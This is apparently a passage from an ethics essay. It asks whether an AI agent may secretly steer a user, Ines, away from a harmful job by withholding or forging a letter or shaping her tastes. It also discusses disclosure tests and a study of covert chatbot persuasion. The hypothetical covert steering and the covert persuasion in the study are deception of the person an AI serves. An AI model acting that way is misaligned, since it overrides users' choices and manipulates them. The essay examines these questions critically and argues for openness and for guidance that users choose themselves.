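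Ines's case differs in an important way, because she could act on what she heard. *Huntington's disease*, a guide for hospital doctors, says that people decline the test mainly because no treatment changes the course of the disease. That may be starting to change. According to *Huntington's disease clinical trials update* (2025), the company uniQure announced that a high dose of its gene therapy had slowed the disease by 75 per cent over three years, in a small trial that compared its patients with patients outside the trial. If such a treatment reaches clinics, many more people will have a reason to take the test. So the low uptake is weak evidence that people would want an agent to keep quiet about a harm they could avoid.

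People also differ in how much they want to know. For *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*, Rensink, Schermer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 Dutch people who knew they carried the gene for Huntington's or a related disease. Most wanted a forecast of when their symptoms would begin. Fewer wanted to know how fast the disease would progress, and four wanted neither forecast. One of the four said that knowing more would get in the way of enjoying the present. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced but did not want to learn whether he had a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease.

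### The right not to know

The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but it also requires doctors to respect a person's wish not to know. The right not to know belongs to the patient, so a doctor cannot use it to justify hiding a diagnosis from someone who has never expressed that wish. Likewise, the agent cannot decide for Ines that she would rather not know.

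Silence can also take a decision away from someone. In 2009 doctors in London diagnosed Huntington's disease in a man who refused to let them tell his pregnant daughter. She found out by accident after the birth, later tested positive, and sued, saying she would have ended the pregnancy had she known. In 2020 the High Court ruled that the hospital had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality, but she lost because the court thought the hospital's decision had been reasonable. The doctors had a stronger reason for silence than the agent has, because they were protecting her father's privacy and the agent is withholding only information about Ines's own future.

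Asking someone "Do you want to know?" suggests there is something to know, which makes it hard to offer people a choice. The agent could avoid this by asking everyone at 18 whether they would want to hear about harms they could avoid, whether they would want to hear about harms nobody could prevent, and how much detail they would like. Ines would then learn nothing from being asked. She might want a short warning about drugs in a particular city but no account of the ten years that would follow if she ignored it.

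Someone who says "don't tell me" about a harm the agent foresees has not given it permission to act, and may want to be left alone entirely. But if Ines said "don't tell me, just keep me safe", she would be consenting in advance to covert steering. The agent would then need to find out what limits she wanted.

### The publicity test

Disclosure can also serve as a test of whether influence is acceptable. Kant wrote in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. Thaler and Sunstein took a similar rule from John Rawls and applied it to nudges. Under this rule, a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens.

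A government can be open about a policy and still hide each use of it. If it announced that it would put subliminal anti-drug messages into television programmes, viewers would know about the policy without noticing the messages. The philosopher Luc Bovens therefore proposed a stricter requirement in 2009, that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge as it happens.

Most of the covert options would stop working if the agent told Ines about them in time, but shaping her tastes would still work. The agent could tell her everything at 22, with dates, and she would still not want to go. So an influence that works even after disclosure is not acceptable unless she can also do something about it.

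Experiments on disclosed nudges raise the same problem in a milder form. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical directive for end-of-life care, with a default already selected, either to prolong life or to relieve discomfort. Some participants learned about the default before they chose, and others learned afterwards and could change their answers. The default still influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 for a default donation to climate protection. In a field experiment in shops at Dutch railway stations, Floor Kroese and colleagues moved healthy food close to the till. The shops sold more of it whether or not a sign explained the purpose.

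These results counter the common complaint that nudges work only when hidden. But they don't show that disclosure gave people control. Customers who read the sign and took an apple may have been happy to accept the help, or they may have taken whatever was nearest. Mary Steffel and colleagues found in 2016 that telling people about a default did little to weaken its effect, while getting them to spell out their preferences between the options did more. That suggests some people who know about an influence still don't correct for it. If the agent puts one letter on top of the other and says so, it should probably also ask Ines what she wants from each job.

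Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave and includes a version of the publicity test: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This is a useful warning sign, and it would flag the forged letter if the agent felt any embarrassment about it. But an agent convinced of its own kindness might feel none, as Byrnes's worry about flattering descriptions suggests. Imagined disclosure also has the same weakness as imagined consent, because the agent supplies the other person's reaction. Telling Ines would be a harder test because she could respond for herself.

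### Eight weeks of secrecy against one open conversation

An agent might keep its influence secret because it thinks secrecy works better. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion in the same experiment. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use and, after four weeks, randomly split the voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, some voters' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

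The open conversation moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it 1 point, which could easily have been chance. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Secrecy mattered mainly because it limited how much of the argument people saw, so these results do not show that people resist an argument more when it is hidden. A chatbot that has to avoid suspicion cannot keep returning to a subject or argue about it at length. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to make the economy come up more often. When the covert chatbot did raise the subject, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also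 measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, when it was likely to be strongest.

An agent trying to persuade Ines in secret would have the same difficulty. It could make passing remarks about the city but could not go through the evidence with her. The experiment is much weaker evidence about withholding a letter, since that would work without persuading her of anything about the city.

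The secrecy was also imperfect. People in the covert group trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did, but they found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. People in the open group thought their chatbot was far more biased, but it still changed their minds. Evidently, people can be persuaded even when they recognise the attempt.

That is encouraging for an agent that wants to be open, but openness does not make it a good adviser. The chatbot argued against whatever people already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the payment in opposite directions. Presumably at least one group moved away from the right answer. An agent that could shift Ines's opinion that far in one conversation would still need to tell her about the friend and the work.

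### Guidance that people choose

People can also steer themselves, which Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig call *self-nudging*. Someone who understands how nudges work can put the biscuits on a high shelf, turn off notifications, or have part of each month's pay go straight into savings. Nobody else has to guess what they want, and they can undo the change if it turns out to be a mistake. The Sunday phone calls from Ines's sister are a precaution of this kind. An agent could help by explaining which precautions usually work and leaving Ines to choose. But she would have to know which danger to prepare for, so self-nudging works best after a warning. It also requires some persistence, which addiction tends to weaken.

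In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal that every chatbot provider offer an optional mode aimed at users' long-term well-being. They argue that companies train chatbots largely to give answers that please people at the time, but someone who keeps asking whether a silent admirer is just busy may eventually need a less comforting answer. Users would choose a *concierge* that does what they ask, a *collaborator* that thinks the problem through with them, or a *coach* that challenges them. When the system disagreed, it would briefly explain why, based on the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

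Laukkonen and colleagues would similarly let people choose between a system that only follows instructions and one that encourages their long-term development. Under either proposal, people would consent to pushback in general and then see each instance of it, which would meet Bovens's stricter requirement.

Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults, labels and menu design can still steer people, and say that somebody should audit these too. For example, a company could call one role "coach" and another "yes-man", and most people would pick the coach. The people who most need a challenge may also be the least likely to ask for one. To find out whether its advice had helped, the system would have to follow people's lives for weeks or months, so the proposal makes follow-up voluntary and limits data collection.

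Because the person has the right to overrule the adviser, the adviser will also sometimes fail to prevent a harm it foresees. If Ines chose the coach, it could tell her about the addiction, explain how it knew, and challenge her reasons for going. It could raise the subject again if she started to waver. If she still wanted the job, it would have to stop arguing, though it could help her look for a flat and give her the address of a good clinic.
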